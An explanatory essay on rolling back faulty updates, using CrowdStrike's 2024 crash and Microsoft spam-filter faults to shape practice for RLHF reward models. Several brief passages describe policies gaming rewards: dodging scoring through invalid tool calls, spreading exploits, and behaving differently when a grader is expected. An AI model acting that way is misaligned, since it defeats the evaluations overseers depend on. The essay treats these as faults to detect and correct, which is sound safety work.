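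**CrowdStrike** sells software that watches computers for signs of attack. It ships its AI models with full software releases. Between releases, it sends smaller files of matching rules to respond to new threats without changing the software. One of these rule files, not an AI model, caused the crash.

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released a rule that made its software try to read an input that did not exist, which crashed Windows. The definitions file for that type of rule listed 21 inputs, but the software supplied only 20. This went unnoticed because the early rules and those in all 12 automated test cases accepted any value for the last input, so the software never tried to read it. The new rule required a specific value there. A validation program approved the rule because the program relied on the same mistaken definition.

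The faulty CrowdStrike update affected millions of Windows devices, according to The Hacker News (2024). Computers running Linux or macOS did not use the file and kept working, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*. By the evening of 29 July, the number of Windows installations online was about 99% of its level the week before the update, a difference within the normal weekly variation of about 1%. The software loads early when a computer starts, so an affected machine might crash again before it could download a corrected file. An update is very hard to undo remotely if it prevents machines from downloading its replacement.

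CrowdStrike had been sending out these rules without a staged release. It now tries each one on a canary, then on successively larger groups, waiting after each step to collect data. It rolls back if it sees crashes, slow performance or a jump in false alarms. Customers can choose when and where they receive the rules. The company also added checks on the number of inputs, now tests every field with specific values, and hired two outside firms to review the code.

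Microsoft's software ran as intended, but at 09:24 UTC on 25 April 2025 its spam model began sending legitimate mail from Gmail accounts to the junk folder because the messages resembled those in spam attacks, according to a news report carried in Digitpatrox's *Microsoft fixes Exchange Online bug flagging Gmail emails as spam*. On 1 May, Microsoft confirmed that returning to the previous model had solved the problem, as BornCity's *Exchange Online* (2025) also reports. Hiroshima University's copy of Microsoft's status list, *M365 Service Status (5 degradations at 2025-05-05 08:04)* (2025), puts the start about 15 hours later, which still gives a duration of nearly six days. Since the old model worked, a refresh presumably caused the fault.

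Microsoft has not identified the check that failed. It might have helped to run the old and new models on the same mail and compare how much of each large provider's mail they marked as spam, which requires no labels. A real wave of spam from Gmail would probably raise both models' figures, while a fault in the new model would raise only the new model's. Microsoft had also had a recent warning, when another machine-learning error sent Adobe's mail to spam from 22 to 24 April (TechRadar, *Microsoft fixes annoying bug which marked Adobe emails as spam*).

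After the Gmail incident, Microsoft promised only to look for ways to reduce false positives, and similar faults continued. Microsoft's *MO1148487* (2025) reports that an anti-spam service had wrongly flagged more than 6,000 web addresses contained in other addresses. Microsoft's *EX1227432* (2026) describes a new rule that quarantined legitimate mail from 5 to 12 February 2026. In September 2026 Microsoft preliminarily attributed delays to mail from outside senders to the enforcement of an anti-spam model, according to a notice copied by IsDown (2026).

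The fault with the 6,000 addresses also shows that correcting a classifier does not undo its past decisions. IsDown's *Outage in Microsoft 365* (2025) logs about five days of updates. Microsoft had to unblock the addresses and then reprocess the affected messages. A separate fault interrupted this work, and more than three days after the start Microsoft found another group of affected addresses.

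### Delivery faults and model faults

Cloudflare's automated test needed three minutes to detect the failure. Trying each file on a few machines for that long before full release would probably have prevented the outage with little delay. The Exchange Online error was harder to catch because the system kept working and its output looked normal. A short canary therefore protects well against delivery faults but less well against faults in the model.

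A reward model can have either kind of fault. In a delivery fault, the model is sound but the training system gives it the wrong input. The system might leave out the instructions that precede a conversation, cut off long answers, or pass images in a field that was empty in every test, much as CrowdStrike's tests never used the last input. The lab can catch many of these faults by sending its anchor pairs through the live training system and comparing the scores with those from its offline tests. The two sets of scores should match almost exactly. The anchor pairs need to cover every kind of input, including images and long conversations.

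The lab must also decide what happens when scoring fails. Cloudflare was moving customers to new routing software at the time of the outage. The old version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who used the score to block bots would have turned away many real visitors.

Returning zero for an unscored answer would be worse in RLHF because zero has no fixed meaning on a reward model's scale. Suppose ordinary answers to a prompt score between −5 and −2, and the system returns 0 whenever an answer is too long to score. Overlong answers would then earn the highest reward, and the policy would learn to write them. The system should instead leave unscored answers out of training and halt if this happens often. The policy can still learn to avoid being scored, as Cursor's coding agent did by making invalid tool calls, so the lab should count the omissions for each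 type of answer.

To catch faults in the reward model itself, a lab can stage the training run. It might train for 50 steps with the new reward model, save the policy, and check whether to halt before continuing. Reasons to halt could include a widening gap between the reward model and a stronger judge, a win rate over the old policy above Meta's 65% limit, or a fall in accuracy on newly labelled answers. The first two can stop a run automatically, but the third has to wait for raters. The trained policy then needs its own staged release to users.

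### How a withdrawn reward model survives in later ones

Restoring an old spam model is enough to make the filter judge the next message as it did before. Restoring an old reward model changes nothing about the policies already trained on the faulty one. Suppose reward model 2 overrates answers with invented citations. Its influence travels down a chain:

reward model 2 → policy 2 → comparisons of policy 2's answers → reward model 3 → policy 3

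If the lab discovers the fault after the last step, withdrawing reward model 2 changes nothing else in the chain. The goblin habit in OpenAI's models is a real example of such persistence, since it lasted through several model generations.

The comparisons need careful handling because some of them are the best evidence for correcting the fault. If raters check citations, reward model 3 learns from their labels to score invented ones lower. But there may be few pairs in which only one answer invents citations. If policy 2 invents citations in 40% of its answers, independently for each answer, there will be about 4,800 such pairs in 10,000. If it does so in 99%, there will be only about 200, and reward model 3 can learn much less about the fault from the same number of comparisons.

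The lab should keep the human labels and discard any that reward model 2 produced. It should also check where reward model 2 filtered data. If that model selected the answers sent to raters, the comparisons may be missing honest answers that had no citations.

The policy carries the fault forward more strongly if training continues from it. Suppose policy 2 invents citations in 90% of answers and the supervised checkpoint did so in 1%. Reward model 3 scores such answers 0.2 points lower than honest ones, and the KL penalty has a strength of 0.1. At the optimum, training multiplies the reference model's odds of inventing a citation by exp(−2), or about 0.14. If the lab uses policy 2 as the reference model, invented citations fall from 90% to 55% of answers. If it uses the supervised checkpoint, they fall to about 0.14%. The results differ because the KL penalty keeps the new policy close to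 the reference model, and policy 2 already has the fault. To bring the rate back down to 1% from policy 2, reward model 3 would have to score answers with invented citations about 0.68 points lower than honest ones.

The lab may also need to roll back its guidelines for raters. Suppose it told them to prefer answers with sources, and this instruction caused the fault. If the lab restores reward model 1 but leaves the instruction in place, the next batch of labels will bring the fault back. The audit will also be misleading, because it will compare a reward model trained under the old guidelines with labels that follow the new ones.

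### Records that make a rollback possible

One of Google's basic principles is that builds should be reproducible, so engineers who build software from the same code next week should get the same program. Reinforcement learning results vary too much between random seeds for a lab to recreate an old policy from its training recipe, so the lab has to keep the policy itself and the records that connect it to everything else.

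| What to store | What it allows after a fault |
|---|---|
| Each reward model, with its input format and score scale | The lab can restore it exactly, or rescore old answers to find when the fault began |
| Policy checkpoints, with the training algorithm's internal state, the reference model and the KL penalty | Training can resume from a point before the fault |
| The reward model used at each training step | The lab can find every policy that the faulty version trained |
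| The policy that wrote each answer, and the probability it gave that answer | The lab can trace the fault into later training data and reweight old comparisons |
| The source, date and guideline version of each label | The lab can remove machine-made labels, or relabel pairs judged under a bad instruction |
| Rejected answers, and the filter that rejected them | Raters can judge good answers that the faulty model kept from them |

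A reward model and its matching guidelines, data list and policy need one shared version number, so that restoring the reward model also restores the rest. The storage required is modest. The weights of an eight-billion-parameter policy take up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, though the optimizer state can take several times as much.

Frequent checkpoints reduce the training a lab has to repeat after a rollback. Suppose an exploit begins to spread at step 640 and the lab notices it at step 900. With a checkpoint every 100 steps, the lab can return to step 600 and repeat 300 steps with a repaired reward model. If it had saved only the starting point, it would have to repeat all 900.

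### What a lab can halt, and when it must restart

In the middle of a run, a lab can stop using the suspect reward model, training the policy, collecting labels on the policy's answers, or releasing the policy to more users. It should also throw away any answers that the suspect model has scored but the policy has not yet trained on. The suspect and restored models may use different scales, so mixing their scores could cause further errors.

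Some effects of the withdrawn policy will continue after a rollback. Existing conversations still contain its answers, and the restored policy may copy their style, as Meta's policy did with earlier turns. The lab should therefore use new conversations to judge whether the rollback worked.

Often the policy can continue training from a recent checkpoint. This is reasonable if the lab has a reliable test for the fault, the checkpoint passes it, and the reward model now scores the fault correctly. Restarting from the supervised checkpoint is the only clean remedy in three situations:

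- The records can't show when the fault entered the policy, so any later checkpoint might contain it.
- The policy has lost so much variety that it no longer produces the good answers training would need to reinforce. The policies that Wolf and colleagues continued after overoptimisation did not recover.
- The lab can't trust its test for the fault. If a policy behaves differently when it expects a grader, more training may teach it to avoid the fault only when it thinks someone is scoring it.

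The supervised checkpoint also has to be free of policy 2's faults. If the lab used policy 2's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, the checkpoint may already produce made-up citations, and the lab has to go back to an earlier checkpoint and rebuild the examples.

### Speed against safety

Staging a repair slowly during RLHF lets the known exploit keep spreading while training continues. If the odds of an exploit grow by half every 100 steps, an exploit in 1% of answers would reach about 7% after 500 more steps. If the lab pauses the run, the exploit stays at 1% until the repair is ready.

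Pausing training delays any improvements from the new policy and can leave expensive computers idle. But the lab can use them for the short test runs it needs to do anyway with the repaired reward model.

A fault in a released policy needs a faster response because it affects users every day. The lab can first restore the previous policy, which has already been through a full release, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. That gives it time to repair the reward model carefully.

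Temporary fixes need an end date. During the Gmail incident, Microsoft told administrators they could create rules to let Gmail messages through. Any rule still in place after 1 May could also let through real spam from Gmail accounts. A lab that adds a hand-written penalty for citations during an emergency should remove it once the repaired reward model is in use, or the policy may learn to leave out genuine sources too.

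The old policy also has to be usable. If the lab has launched image generation since releasing it, the old policy may not be able to handle the requests users now make, and the old reward model may not be able to score responses to them. To find such problems in advance, the lab can restore the previous version for a small group of users every few months and time how long this takes.
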